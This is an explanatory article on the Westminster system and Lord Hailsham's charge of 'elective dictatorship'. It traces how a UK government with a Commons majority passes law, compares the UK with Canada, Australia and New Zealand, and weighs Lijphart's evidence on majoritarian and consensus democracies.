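# Elective dictatorship and democracies that rely on norms instead of formal vetoes

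## How does a Westminster system work, and where can a government be stopped?

A Westminster system is parliamentary government on the British model. Ministers sit in the legislature and hold office as long as its elected house supports them. The United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand each have a version of it. In the British version, a government that controls the elected house can change almost any law, including the laws that limit its own power. In 1976 the Conservative politician Lord Hailsham warned that this amounted to an "elective dictatorship". Defenders reply that voters can remove such a government, and that unwritten rules, politicians' self-restraint and an impartial civil service limit what it does between elections. Governments have begun to hand some of their officials' work to AI systems, which adds a new issue to the debate about those limits.

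Political scientists call an institution a veto point if the law requires its consent before a government can act. A US president who wants a new statute needs the consent of both the House of Representatives and the Senate, either of which the other party may control, and the courts may later strike the statute down. A British prime minister with a majority in the House of Commons, the elected lower house, needs much less to pass one. A low-veto democracy is a country like Britain, where a government with a parliamentary majority faces few veto points that it does not control.

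### The working parts

The central doctrine of the British constitution is parliamentary sovereignty, which means that Parliament can make or repeal any law and no court can strike down its Acts. Most countries require a harder procedure to change their constitutions, such as a two-thirds vote or a referendum. In the UK, the only procedural requirement is a simple majority in Parliament, as *Review of the UK Constitution* (Sargeant, Coulter and colleagues, 2023) points out. Its example is the Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011, which removed the prime minister's control over the timing of elections until a later Parliament reversed the change.

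Parliament is sovereign, so ministers are legally bound by it like anyone else, but they usually control it because the system fuses the executive with the legislature. Voters elect only the 650 members of the Commons (MPs). The monarch appoints as prime minister the person best able to command the confidence of the Commons, usually the leader of the largest party, and the prime minister picks ministers from the Commons and from the House of Lords, the unelected second chamber. A government that loses a vote of confidence must resign or seek an election, which last happened in 1979. A party with a secure majority can also change the prime minister between elections, as Labour did in July 2026 when Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer.

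Party whips are MPs who hold the majority together by telling their colleagues how to vote and finding out early who might refuse. No law obliges an MP to follow them, but a rebel may lose the chance of promotion and, in serious cases, membership of the parliamentary party. Within weeks of taking office, Starmer suspended seven Labour MPs for voting against him on child benefits.

Ministers can make some decisions without a parliamentary vote. The prerogative consists of the Crown's legal powers that do not come from statute, such as making treaties and sending troops abroad. The monarch exercises nearly all of these powers on ministers' advice, but may use a few, called the reserve powers, without that advice or against it.

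Much of this rests on conventions, which are constitutional rules that office-holders treat as binding although no court enforces them. One is the duty to resign after losing the confidence of the Commons. Sargeant and colleagues call the system "in theory self-regulating", since it depends on people restraining themselves and on political consequences for those who do not. Their evidence that self-regulation has weakened includes a series of Acts on matters devolved to Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland. UK governments took these Acts through Parliament without the consent of the legislatures concerned, which convention called for but the law did not require.

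### From a third of the votes to a large majority

How much power this gives a government depends on how easily one party can win a majority, and the British voting system makes it fairly easy. Under first past the post, each constituency elects one MP, and the candidate with the most votes wins even if most voters there chose somebody else.

In July 2024 Labour won 33.7% of the UK vote and 411 seats, or 63.2% of the Commons according to *A System Out of Step* (2024) by the Electoral Reform Society, which campaigns for proportional representation. No party since the war had formed a majority government on so low a share of the vote, according to Miori and Green's *The Most Disproportionate UK Election*. Reform UK, a party of the right, took 14.3% of the vote and five seats. Turnout was also low, so about one registered voter in five chose Labour (9.7 million of 48.2 million, according to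 the official figures in UK Parliament's *Results for a UK general election on 4 July 2024 Great Britain*).

Labour won in 2024 with fewer votes than in 2019, when it lost badly, because its votes fell in different places. Miori and Green sort a party's votes into those cast for losing candidates, those that winners did not need, and those that secured a seat. The share of Labour's votes that went to losing candidates fell from half in 2019 to 21.7% in 2024. Miori and Green trace the change to tactical voting between Labour and Liberal Democrat supporters, Reform UK splitting the vote on the right, and large swings in Scotland, and they conclude that the majority had little to do with Labour's popularity. A majority won this way has the same legal powers as any other. The government had 172 more MPs than the rest of the House of Commons combined, so it could still win a vote if more than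 eighty of them voted with the other side.

### A contested bill, from Cabinet to royal assent

The Employment Rights Act 2025, which widened workers' protection against dismissal among many other things, shows the whole route a bill takes. Labour promised to introduce the bill within 100 days of taking office and did so in October 2024, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025).

A bill meets its first obstacles inside the government. A department must bid for a place in the legislative programme, and the Cabinet committee that allots the places usually receives about twice as many bids as it has room for, according to the UK Government's *Guide to Making Legislation* (2025). Another Cabinet committee must agree the policy before the government's specialist lawyers start drafting. Ministers therefore stop many proposals before any MP has seen them. But collective agreement is a convention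 and a working rule of government, and a determined prime minister can persuade a reluctant colleague or, in the end, dismiss them. The minister in charge also has a legal duty to sign a statement on whether the bill is compatible with the European Convention on Human Rights. This is a weak check, since the Human Rights Act 1998 lets the minister declare that he or she cannot vouch for the bill's compatibility but wants to go ahead anyway.

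In the Commons, a bill goes through a debate on its principle (second reading), detailed examination in committee, a report stage at which all MPs can propose changes, and a final vote (third reading). The Commons has a legal veto because a bill falls if a majority votes against it. The government relies on its own majority to prevent this, and can also use it to set the timetable. According to the order printed in UK Parliament's *Immigration and Asylum Bill (Amendment Paper)* (2026), the Commons agreed in July that the committee on that bill must finish by 3 November and that the report stage and third reading must together fit into a single day.

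That bill also shows what government backbenchers can do. It lengthened the normal wait for permanent settlement from five years to ten, and low-paid care workers faced fifteen. More than 100 MPs wrote to the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, threatening to vote against it, enough to defeat the government if all of them were government MPs and carried out the threat. She let care workers already in the country stay on the five-year path, subject to conditions on pay and date of arrival, and the bill passed by 290 votes to 94 on 17 November, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s House of Commons passes controversial immigration Bill*. Only fourteen Labour MPs opposed it at the end, according to Quinn's *Mahmood's immigration crackdown clears Commons despite Labour backbench rebellion*. Counting the government's defeats would miss this restraint, because the bargaining took place before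 the vote. The restraint was also narrow, since about 500,000 people would still wait longer than under the old rules.

The House of Lords takes a bill through similar stages, but the government has no majority there and cannot impose a timetable. By law the Lords may amend most bills or refuse to pass them, but by convention they limit their use of these powers when a bill carries out a promise from the governing party's election manifesto. *The Salisbury-Addison Convention* explains that peers give such a bill a second reading, avoid "wrecking amendments" that would defeat its purpose, and return it to the Commons in reasonable time. They can still ask for changes, and if the two houses disagree, the bill goes back and forth between them in a stage called ping-pong.

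In the autumn of 2025, the Employment Rights Bill went back and forth between the Commons and the Lords, a process known as ping-pong. Labour's manifesto had promised protection from unfair dismissal from the first day in a job. The Lords wanted a six-month qualifying period in place of the existing two years (Irwin Mitchell, *Employment Rights Bill finally passed*, 2025). The government gave up the first-day right and accepted six months, but peers then resisted its proposal to abolish the cap on compensation. They defeated the government again on 10 December, while Starmer was nominating 25 new Labour peers to strengthen his party's position in the Lords (Nation.Cymru, *No 10 determined to pass workers’ rights Bill before Christmas despite setback*, 2025). The peers gave way six days later, which Brightmine's *Employment Rights Bill clears Lords* (2025) attributes to assurances from ministers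 and pressure from business groups to end the stand-off.

Royal assent followed on 18 December. A bill legally needs assent to become an Act, but by convention the monarch always gives it, and none has refused since 1708. The courts can then interpret the Act or declare it incompatible with human rights, but the declaration leaves it in force. Judges have more power over what ministers do under an Act or the prerogative, because they can quash a decision that goes beyond the minister's legal powers. A government with a majority can then ask Parliament to change the law.

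### How the Commons can overrule the Lords

Peers who dig in against the Commons can win time but, for nearly all bills, no more than that. Until 1911 the Lords could block any bill outright. They lost that power after a crisis over the budget of 1909, and the rules now in force come from the *Parliament Act 1911* as the *Parliament Act 1949* amended it. A money bill, which deals only with taxation, public spending or government borrowing, can become law one month after it reaches the Lords, whatever they do with it. Any other public bill can become law without the Lords' consent on the following conditions:

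- The Commons passes the bill in two successive sessions, which usually last about a year each, and sends it to the Lords at least a month before the end of each.
- The Lords reject it both times. Failing to pass it counts as rejection, and so does insisting on amendments that the Commons will not accept.
- At least one year separates the Commons' second reading in the first session from its final approval in the second.
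- The bill stays the same, apart from updating and changes that the Lords themselves proposed.

The Speaker, who presides over the Commons, certifies that the conditions hold, and no court may question the certificate. In practice the procedure delays a bill by at least 13 months, according to the Institute for Government's *The Parliament Acts*. Governments have used it for only seven bills other than money bills, most recently the ban on hunting with dogs in 2004. The threat of using the procedure matters more than its use, since peers see little point in defeating a bill that will come back in a form they cannot stop. But ministers also want to avoid the delay, which helps to explain why the Lords could extract a concession on employment rights from a government with a majority of more than 170.

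Delay also gives MPs time to change their minds. In June 2025 the Commons passed a backbencher's bill to legalise assisted dying in England and Wales, with a majority of 23. The government was neutral, so the bill had neither the whips' backing nor the protection of the manifesto convention. It ran out of time in the Lords in April 2026, with more than 1,200 amendments tabled. Seven peers had tabled or sponsored over 800 of them, as LBC's *Over 100 peers say Lords ‘failed’ on assisted dying* reports. Supporters brought back an identical bill and hoped to use the Parliament Acts if peers obstructed it again, but MPs rejected it by 286 votes to 270 on 11 September 2026, according to Vanguard's *UK lawmakers throw out bill to legalise assisted dying* (2026).

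The Acts do not cover bills that begin in the Lords, or delegated legislation, which is law that ministers make under powers given by an Act. The most important exception is a bill to extend the life of a Parliament beyond five years. This still needs the Lords' consent, so a government cannot use its Commons majority alone to postpone the deadline for a general election.

This veto has two weaknesses. First, a government might use the Parliament Acts to remove the exception, then use them again to postpone the election. When opponents of the hunting ban challenged the 1949 Act in *Jackson* in 2005, the judges upheld it. Most of them thought that using the Acts in these two steps would be unlawful, but they did not have to decide the point. Second, no law limits the number of peers a prime minister may nominate, so a government could in time obtain the Lords' consent by appointing enough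 supporters.

### Four countries under one label

The British arrangement is an extreme case even among its relatives.

| | Second chamber | Federal? | Can courts strike down statutes? | Voting system for the elected or lower house | Written constitution? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | House of Lords, unelected; can delay most bills for about a year | No; Parliament has devolved powers and can legally take them back | No | First past the post | No single document; an ordinary Act can change any part |
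| New Zealand | None since 1951 | No | No | Mixed-member proportional since 1996 | No single document; a few electoral rules need 75% of MPs or a referendum |
| Canada | Senate, appointed; can legally reject any ordinary bill but seldom does | Yes, ten provinces | Yes, though legislatures can override some rights for five years at a time | First past the post | Yes; most major changes need seven provinces with half the population |
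| Australia | Senate, elected by proportional representation; can reject any bill | Yes, six states | Yes, though there is no national bill of rights | Preferential voting in single-member seats | Yes; changes need a referendum, won nationally and in four states |

Canada and Australia also draw their ministers from the legislature, but their governments face vetoes that a British government does not. Even with a majority in the House of Commons, a Canadian government cannot legislate on matters that the constitution reserves to the provinces, and the Supreme Court will strike down statutes that do so. The Canadian Senate has the formal power to block bills, but by convention its appointed members usually yield to the elected house, much as British peers do.

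Australian senators have their own voters and feel no such duty to yield. Governments seldom hold a majority in the Senate (John Howard's, from 2005 to 2007, was the last), so most contested bills need votes from outside the governing party. The only way for a prime minister to break a deadlock is slow and risky. If the Senate refuses the same bill twice, three months apart, the governor-general, who represents the monarch, can dissolve both houses for an election. If the new Senate still refuses, the two houses vote together.

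New Zealand has the fewest formal vetoes of the four, with no second chamber, no states and no court that can strike down a statute. The usual constraint on a government there is its need for support from other parties, because a single party rarely wins a majority under proportional representation.

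## What did Hailsham mean by "elective dictatorship"?

Lord Hailsham used "elective dictatorship" to mean that voters choose a government every few years and that almost nothing in law limits what it does in between. He gave this warning in the BBC's annual Richard Dimbleby Lecture in October 1976, when his party, the Conservatives, was in opposition. Hailsham, born Quintin Hogg, was a barrister who had served in the Cabinet as Lord Chancellor from 1970 to 1974, when the Lord Chancellor also headed the judiciary.

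Labour had won the October 1974 election with about 39% of the vote and a majority of three seats, and James Callaghan had replaced Harold Wilson as prime minister in spring 1976. The lecture's exact date is uncertain. Churchill Archives Centre's *Elective Dictatorship* (2011), a catalogue entry for a file of Hailsham's papers, dates it to 9 October. TheTVDB's *Lord Hailsham* (2015), an entry in a user-edited television database, gives 14 October for the broadcast. The file contains a letter of congratulation written on 15 October, which fits the later date better, but both dates could be right if the BBC recorded the lecture in advance.

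### The argument of the lecture

Hailsham started from parliamentary sovereignty, a system he described as "absolute in theory, if hitherto thought tolerable in practice" (quoted in Aldons, 2002, *The 'Elective Dictatorship'*). He thought it had been tolerable because of "political and moral" limits (quoted from the lecture by Julian Petley of Brunel University London), which were the consciences of MPs, regular elections, and the checks that the parts of Parliament place on one another.

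He then argued that these limits had weakened. The Lords had lost most of their power to obstruct, so the sovereignty of Parliament had become the sovereignty of the Commons, and the government had gained control of the Commons. Until recently, he said, the opposition and the government's own backbenchers had restrained ministers, and debate had mattered. Now the whips and the party caucus decided the outcome. The state had also grown, so whoever controlled the Commons controlled much more than before. Hailsham listed the civil service with the whips and the party machine among the things a government controls, not among the restraints on it.

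Hailsham also attacked the "doctrine of the mandate", the belief that an election victory entitles a party to carry out everything in its manifesto, which is why a government with a majority of three worried him. He said that parties write manifestos to attract votes and then treat them as holy writ. Activists and pressure groups insist on every promise "however small the majority", so a minority of the country can impose changes that it hopes nobody will reverse. As Petley points out, Hailsham was complaining about governments with slim majorities, not landslides.

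Neither the idea nor the phrase was new. The Parliament of Australia's *Papers on Parliament No. 22* traces the idea back to Victorian writers such as John Morley, who thought a prime minister was as powerful as a dictator as long as the Commons supported him. The political theorist Harold Laski drew a similar conclusion from the crisis of 1931, but added that fear of a parliamentary revolt tempered the dictatorship. According to Richard Johnson, a politics lecturer at Queen Mary, University of London, Hailsham was using the phrase by the 1966 general election and repeated the charge over the next thirteen years whenever Labour was in office.

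### What he wanted, and what Parliament enacted

In 1968 Hailsham called for a constitutional convention to restrict Parliament's powers. His plan, as Johnson describes it, included regional parliaments, a bill of rights and fixed terms between elections. It would also let judges override an Act that they found unconstitutional, or that Parliament had passed without "adequate debate". By 1976 he wanted "nothing less than a written constitution", with a way of enforcing its limits on Parliament. He also came to favour an elected second chamber.

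| Remedy | What has happened since |
|---|---|
| Written constitution limiting Parliament | No government has introduced one |
| Bill of rights | The Human Rights Act 1998 lets people rely on the European Convention on Human Rights in British courts |
| Judicial power to override Acts | Judges can declare an Act incompatible with Convention rights, but it stays in force |
| Regional parliaments | Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland gained devolved legislatures in the late 1990s; England has regional mayors but no regional parliaments |
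| Fixed-term parliaments | Parliament adopted them in 2011 and abandoned them in 2022 |
| Elected second chamber | Most hereditary peers lost their seats in 1999, but voters still do not elect the Lords |

Johnson finds it ironic that Tony Blair's Labour government came closest to carrying out this programme. But the government left out the part Hailsham had called the essence of the matter. A later majority can repeal any of the reforms in the table, as one did with fixed terms.

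### Hailsham back in office

After the Conservatives won the 1979 election, Hailsham returned as Lord Chancellor and served until 1987. Aldons accuses him of changing his position. In a 1982 lecture, Hailsham still called the government's control of the legislature a "dangerous development", but he did not use the phrase "elective dictatorship" or repeat his call for a new constitution. Ferdinand Mount had made a similar complaint about Hailsham's first spell in the post. In *Bicyclist of the apocalypse*, a review of Hailsham's book *The Dilemma of Democracy*, Mount (1978) asked whether it was loyal of Hailsham to pour scorn on the laws of a government in which he had sat "without audible dissent".

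Hailsham (1983) returned to the subject in *Hamlyn Revisited*, in a chapter titled "Elective Dictatorship" on how government had changed. His evidence was mostly about scale. The Liberal government of 1911 had enacted about 450 pages of general legislation, whereas the Labour government of 1975 and the Conservative government of 1979–80 had each passed more than 3,000. He guessed that delegated legislation added another 10,000 pages. In the 1880s MPs had spent sixteen nights on the opening debates of the Irish Home Rule Bill. A century later, even the most important constitutional bills got about two days at second reading. Hardly any recent government had won the support of most of the electorate, yet almost all claimed a mandate for every item in their manifestos.

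These are his complaints of 1976 with figures added, and he applied them to his own side as well as to Labour. But he no longer drew the same conclusion. He asked whether Britain should have devolved government, another voting system and a statement of human rights against which people could challenge legislation, but declined to repeat his answers, which he said others had ignored or rejected. He thought that if the country ever accepted any of them, it would do so piecemeal and after a crisis. He still wanted an elected second chamber. Yet he also praised the unwritten constitution as more flexible than written ones, and agreed with the two main parties that proportional representation could make government unstable.

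The change of tone may owe something to Hailsham's position, since a Cabinet minister could hardly have campaigned in public against the powers of his own government. But the substance had also changed, because in 1976 he wanted law to restrain those in power, while in 1983 he appealed to self-restraint, writing that representative government would last only while citizens "use their powers within the limitations required for its survival".

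### Who has used the phrase since

Politicians have mostly used the phrase when their party was out of power. During the 2001 election campaign, the Conservatives warned that another Labour landslide would produce an elective dictatorship. Aldons notes that the warning came from Margaret Thatcher, whose own governments had faced the same accusation. The legal historian John Baker applied the phrase to the Blair and Brown governments in a 2009 lecture, later published in *The Unwritten Constitution of the United Kingdom* (Baker 2012). He complained that power had moved from the Cabinet and a professional civil service to the prime minister and his special advisers.

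Petley applied the phrase to Hailsham's own party, the Conservatives, in 2019. Boris Johnson's government had tried to suspend Parliament, and ministers had hinted that they might not obey an Act requiring the prime minister to ask for a delay to Brexit. Petley wondered whether Hailsham could have imagined such a threat from the Conservatives. The phrase fits this case only loosely, because Hailsham feared a government that controlled the Commons, whereas Johnson had lost control of it and MPs had passed the Act against his wishes.

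By 2026 the worry was about who might govern next. In September the historian Lord Hennessy warned that constitutional defences needed strengthening against a future authoritarian government (PoliticsHome, *Our unwritten constitution leaves us vulnerable to a future authoritarian government*, 2026). *The UK Has Few Legal Barriers to an Authoritarian Takeover of Whitehall* (Mortimer, 2026) reported a similar warning from constitutional experts in November. A former senior civil servant told Mortimer that Hungary under Viktor Orbán and the United States under Donald Trump showed how quickly safeguards could disappear. The voting system adds to the worry. In June a column in the Portuguese newspaper Sol, *Deputando no Reino Unido* (2026), observed that Reform UK could win an absolute majority with the 27% it then had in the polls, a much smaller share than the one that troubled Hailsham.

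Andy Burnham backed a written constitution, Hailsham's main remedy, within weeks of becoming prime minister (The Straits Times, *New British Prime Minister Andy Burnham signals support for a written Constitution*). Unlike Hailsham, he mainly wants to protect the regions' share of power against London. In September he also announced a national commission on electoral reform (Barber, 2026, *Campaigners hail ‘historic moment’ as Andy Burnham announces national commission*). Quick results look unlikely, since a parliamentary committee spent five years on the options for a written constitution and found no clear consensus in 2015. Green, in *A Burnham premiership looks promising for constitutional reform*, expects no fundamental change before the next general election.

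### Was he right?

Aldons calls the phrase alarmist. He argues that it depends on comparing modern parliaments with a nineteenth-century golden age, when MPs could dismiss governments but few people could vote for MPs, and that it takes no account of the press, public opinion and organised interest groups. These are fair criticisms of Hailsham's history. But Aldons was writing mainly about Australia, where the Senate, the states and the courts all limit the government, and he concedes that Hailsham was concerned with a sovereign parliament, which Australia does not have. His case is therefore weaker for Britain. He also cites Mount's later objection that the phrase contradicts itself because dictators do not get elected. That objection is to the word "dictatorship" and does not settle how much a government can do between elections. David Hamer, a former Australian senator who accepted Hailsham's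 diagnosis, thought elections were a crude form of control because three years or more is a long time to leave any group with so much power.

The events of the 1970s are a bigger problem for the thesis, because the Commons was restraining the government that Hailsham had accused of controlling it. Mount pointed out in 1978 that the government had "considerable difficulty in getting any legislation of consequence through Parliament". Callaghan had lost his majority within a year of taking office, and from March 1977 he depended on a pact with the Liberals.

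Mount's own examples partly support Hailsham. The Act that stopped manufacturers from fixing shop prices and the Act that took Britain into the European Communities both made large changes, yet the first got through the Commons with majorities as low as one and the second with majorities in single figures. Mount approved of both and feared that Hailsham's constitution would have blocked them. Hailsham was consistent, since he wrote in his book that a more representative House of Lords would have stopped two major reforms by his own party's government, and that it would have been right to do so. The record of these years suggests that a small majority does restrain a government, but only by accident, because it depends on the last election result and disappears when a party wins by a hundred seats.

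Richard Johnson thinks governments with large majorities are also strongly restrained, because their MPs want to keep their seats and turn on a leader who is losing them votes. Conservative MPs forced Boris Johnson out in 2022 after by-election defeats in seats they had thought safe. Sol attributes Starmer's fall partly to revolts by Labour MPs and to dreadful local election results in May 2026, which fits the same pattern.

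Baker doubts that this protects the constitution. In 2003 the Blair government proposed a clause to stop the courts reviewing the decisions of a new asylum and immigration tribunal, even when it had got the law wrong or treated someone unfairly. The Lord Chief Justice, a former Lord Chancellor and a Commons committee all condemned the clause. Only a junior minister defended it in debate, yet the Commons passed the bill, with just 35 Labour MPs voting against. The government retreated when another former Lord Chancellor, Lord Irvine, threatened to speak against the clause in the Lords. MPs had little to fear from their constituents over asylum appeals, so the threat to their seats that brought down Boris Johnson did not apply. The episode also counts against Hailsham's claim that the other restraints had gone, because the unelected Lords still restrained the government.

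Removing a prime minister does not reduce the powers of the office either. When Burnham took over from Starmer, the Reform UK leader Nigel Farage called it "a coup". Critics replied that the rules allowed the change and that Labour still had a majority of 156 (Barber, 2026, *Reform’s claim Andy Burnham becoming prime minister “is a coup” gets dismantled*). They were right, and the same rules gave Burnham every power Starmer had.

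Critics also object to Hailsham's remedy. Johnson says that it would have given the final say to judges, whom voters cannot remove. Lord Denning, one of England's most senior judges, took the opposite view in his own Dimbleby Lecture in 1980, arguing that the law was the only restraint on power that people could rely on. Mount doubted that legal limits would hold at all. Hailsham had praised South Africa's courts for using protected clauses of the constitution against apartheid laws, but the government got round those clauses by packing the Senate with its supporters. The clauses delayed the removal of mixed-race voters from the common electoral roll by about five years but did not prevent it.

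Johnson's last argument is that a government's freedom to act is an advantage. He credits it with the creation of the National Health Service, for which Labour nationalised private hospitals with little or no compensation. Morgan McSweeney, Starmer's former chief of staff, made a similar case to a House of Lords committee in November 2026. He said that governments that cannot deliver lose public trust, and that this benefits populists who want to weaken democratic institutions. He wanted fewer constraints on ministers and thought that elections, parties and Parliament would be enough protection. Monaghan (2026), in *What stops a prime minister who doesn’t want to be stopped?*, takes McSweeney's frustration seriously but answers that someone with much less respect for the rules than Starmer could one day hold the same powers.

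## Do democracies with fewer vetoes perform worse?

According to *Patterns of Democracy*, the best-known comparison of democracies, formal vetoes make little difference to how well a country is governed. Countries where several parties share power have better records than countries where one party governs alone, but it is unclear how much of the difference is due to power-sharing. The political scientist Arend Lijphart first published the book in 1999, and the second edition (Lijphart, 2012) covers 36 democracies up to 2010. He set out to test the belief that a government able to act alone governs more effectively, which bears directly on McSweeney's case for freeing ministers from constraints.

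### Two ways of dividing power

Lijphart distinguishes two types of democracy. Majoritarian democracy concentrates power in a bare majority, and often in a party most voters did not choose. Consensus democracy spreads power among as many parties and institutions as possible. He measured ten features of each country and found that the features form two separate groups, which he calls dimensions. Each row of the table lists the majoritarian option first.

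| Executives-parties dimension | Federal-unitary dimension |
|---|---|
| One-party cabinets or broad coalitions | Centralised or federal government |
| A dominant executive or a balance with the legislature | One chamber or two equally strong ones |
| Two parties or many | A constitution that a simple majority can change, or one that needs a larger majority |
| Disproportional or proportional elections | Legislature or courts have the last word on whether a law is constitutional |
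| Interest groups that compete freely, or groups that bargain with government ("corporatism") | A dependent or an independent central bank |

Most veto points, such as a strong second chamber or a constitutional court, belong to the federal-unitary dimension. A coalition partner, which belongs to the executives-parties dimension, also restrains a government, because the government may lose its majority if it acts without the partner's consent, even though no law requires that consent.

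To count parties, Lijphart uses an index called the effective number of parties, which gives large parties more weight than small ones:

N = 1 / Σs²

Here s is each party's share of the seats. If three parties hold 50%, 30% and 20%, the squares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. They add up to 0.38, and 1 divided by 0.38 is about 2.6. Two equal parties would give exactly 2.

The Gallagher index measures how far an election result departs from proportionality:

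G = √(½ Σ(v − s)²)

In this formula, v is a party's percentage of the votes and s is its percentage of the seats. Squaring the gaps makes one large gap count for more than several small ones. In the British election of 2024, Labour's share of the seats was 29.5 points higher than its share of the votes, and Reform UK's was about 13.5 points lower. Those two gaps alone give an index of about 23, and including the other parties can only raise it. Britain's index averaged 11.7 from 1945 to 2010, and no country in Lijphart's study averaged more than 22.

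Lijphart then combined the five features on each dimension into a single score. Zero is the average of the 36 countries, each unit is one standard deviation, and negative scores are more majoritarian. These are the figures for 1981–2010:

| | Effective number of parties | Gallagher index | Executives-parties score | Federal-unitary score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 2.27 | 16.0 | −1.48 | −1.12 |
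| New Zealand | 2.66 | 9.1 | −0.17 | −1.65 |
| Canada | 2.66 | 13.1 | −1.03 | +1.81 |
| Australia | 2.19 | 10.1 | −0.65 | +1.58 |

Only Botswana and Jamaica were more majoritarian than the UK on the executives-parties dimension, and only New Zealand was more majoritarian on the federal-unitary dimension. New Zealand moved towards the centre on the executives-parties dimension after adopting proportional representation in the 1990s. Canada and Australia combine strong governing parties with strong federal checks.

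### What the comparison found

The chapter *Effective Government and Policy-Making* (Lijphart 2012) tests a belief that many political scientists once took for granted, that one-party governments are more effective because they can decide quickly and follow a coherent plan. Lijphart replies that a fast decision may be a bad one. He thinks a slower debate would probably have prevented the poll tax, a British local tax of the 1980s. He adds that frequent swings between parties can make policy less steady, and that policies with broad support are easier to carry out.

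Lijphart used regressions to estimate how each outcome changes with a country's executives-parties score, holding economic development and population size constant. For violence, he also controlled for social divisions. He removed countries with extreme values. A typical consensus democracy lies about two standard deviations from a typical majoritarian one, so he doubled each estimate to get the gap between them. The results on representation, turnout and welfare come from a companion chapter, *The Quality of Democracy and a “Kinder, Gentler” Democracy* (Lijphart 2012).

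| Outcome | Typical consensus democracy compared with typical majoritarian one | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Government effectiveness (expert ratings, −2.5 to +2.5) | 0.25 higher | 36 |
| Freedom from corruption (0 to 10) | 0.95 higher | 35 |
| Annual inflation | 2.8 to 3.0 points lower | 26–30 |
| Unemployment, 1981–2009 | 3.6 points lower | 20 |
| Unemployment, 1991–2009 | 1.6 points lower (not significant) | 29 |
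| Annual growth per head, 1991–2009 | 0.3 points lower (not significant) | 31 |
| Political stability and absence of violence (−2.5 to +2.5) | 0.38 higher | 34 |
| Women's share of seats in parliament, 2010 | 8.9 points higher | 36 |
| Turnout, 1981–2010 | 6.4 points higher | 36 |
| Net public social spending, 2005 | 4.7% of GDP higher | 22 |

Consensus democracies did better on sixteen of the seventeen measures of governance and the economy, and nine of those results were statistically significant. They also had more equal incomes. Lijphart puts the gap at more than nine points on the Gini index, where 0 is complete equality and 100 is complete inequality, but doubling his own estimate gives about seven.

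By contrast, when Lijphart repeated the regressions with scores on the federal-unitary dimension, nearly all the effects were tiny and statistically insignificant. Federalism, strong second chambers and constitutional courts were associated with neither better nor worse government on his measures. This gives little support to the claim that formal vetoes cause poor results, or to the claim that they improve everyday policy. However, a sample of 36 countries could miss a modest effect, so the finding does not prove that vetoes make no difference.

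### How strong is the evidence?

Lijphart considers his main conclusion to be that majoritarian democracies are not better at governing. His figures support this more firmly than they support the claim that consensus democracies are better. He used one-tailed tests, which look for an effect only in the expected direction and so are easier to pass. Under the more usual two-tailed test, only four of the nine significant results on governance and the economy would remain significant at the 5% level. All four concern inflation, measured in two ways over two overlapping periods, so they amount to roughly one finding. The results on women's representation, income inequality and political stability are stronger and would remain significant.

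Removing extreme cases also helped his argument in places. He left Israel and Uruguay out of the inflation comparisons, and India and Israel out of the expert ratings of violence. All three countries are on the consensus side of his map. He had a reason, since Israeli inflation reached almost 400% in 1984 and one such figure can distort a regression. But two of his most favourable findings therefore leave out consensus democracies with very poor records. He also dropped the UK from the counts of violent events because of the conflict in Northern Ireland, and that exclusion probably worked against his argument.

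Countries also differ in ways that two or three controls cannot capture, which is a harder problem. Fifteen of the 36 countries are Britain and its former possessions, and most of those are majoritarian. The consensus group includes the Nordic countries and much of continental Europe. A difference between the groups could therefore come from colonial history, trade unions or religion as well as political institutions. Lijphart partly accepts this in *Conclusions and Recommendations* (Lijphart 2012). He thinks it more plausible that a consensual culture produced both the institutions and the generous social policies than that the institutions produced the policies. If so, a majoritarian country that copied the institutions might not get the policies.

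His partial answer is that institutions can also change a culture. Switzerland had five civil wars between the sixteenth and nineteenth centuries, and Austria had one in 1934, yet both later became models of compromise. Belgium, India and Israel have consensus institutions without a consensual culture. These examples show that a country does not need a history of agreement to share power, but not how much of its later performance comes from power-sharing.

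Critics also object that each dimension combines features that may have separate effects. Corporatism is the clearest case. Governments, unions and employers can agree on wages without a coalition cabinet, and such agreements might explain low inflation by themselves. Lijphart concedes that corporatism has no structural link to the other four features on its dimension. Giuliani, a political scientist at the University of Milan, therefore separated its effect from that of the other consensus institutions when he reran some of the 2012 analyses. This matters for reform because a country might get some of the benefits from wage bargaining while keeping one-party government.

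The dimensions are also in doubt. An attempt to reproduce those of the 1999 edition failed. It used data from Varieties of Democracy, a large database on political institutions. The pattern may depend on how Lijphart chose to score each country. A single feature, such as proportional representation, could still have an effect, but the failure is a reason to study the features one at a time.

Other researchers have made similar comparisons with mixed results, which Lijphart reports fairly. Torsten Persson and Guido Tabellini studied 85 democracies in the 1990s and found that proportional representation led to larger budget deficits but had no clear effect on growth or corruption. Carl Henrik Knutsen studied more than a hundred countries from the nineteenth century on and found that proportional representation raised growth.

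### Can voters throw a government out?

Defenders of majoritarian democracy also argue that, whatever its economic results, it makes governments more accountable. When one party governs alone, voters know whom to blame and can remove it at the next election. In a coalition, each party can blame the others, and a party that loses votes may stay in office by finding new partners.

Lijphart accepts the argument for countries with only two serious parties, but doubts that it fits Britain. Every British government re-elected since 1945 won even though most voters chose other parties. In 2005, for example, 64.8% did so and Labour still kept its majority. He also points out that cabinets change more often in consensus democracies.

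That last point is weaker than it looks, because many of those changes are partial and party leaders may arrange them without an election. In Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Switzerland, no election or negotiation from the late 1940s to 2010 replaced all the governing parties at once. British voters can replace the whole government in one election, as they did in 2024 when they voted out the Conservatives. The majoritarian system therefore gives voters a powerful way to dismiss a government, though it may also keep in office a government that most of them oppose. This protection also depends on the next election being fair, and a government with few constraints may be able to influence whether it is.

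### Are these democracies easier to subvert?

Average inflation and turnout are weak evidence of what happens when a government tries to stay in power by changing the rules. Lijphart's study is poorly suited to this question because he included only countries that were still democratic. For the second edition he dropped Colombia, Venezuela and Papua New Guinea, which no longer met the standard for a free democracy set by Freedom House, a US organisation that rates political rights. A study of democratic failure would have to include such countries and compare them with those that stayed democratic.

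His data show that a democracy can last a long time with few formal vetoes. New Zealand, the UK, Sweden, Iceland and Israel had the lowest federal-unitary scores over the whole period, and all five met his standard in 2010. New Zealand ranked second to Denmark on a rating of political participation and free expression. Having few vetoes does not by itself make a government abuse its power, but it matters more if the government already wants to.

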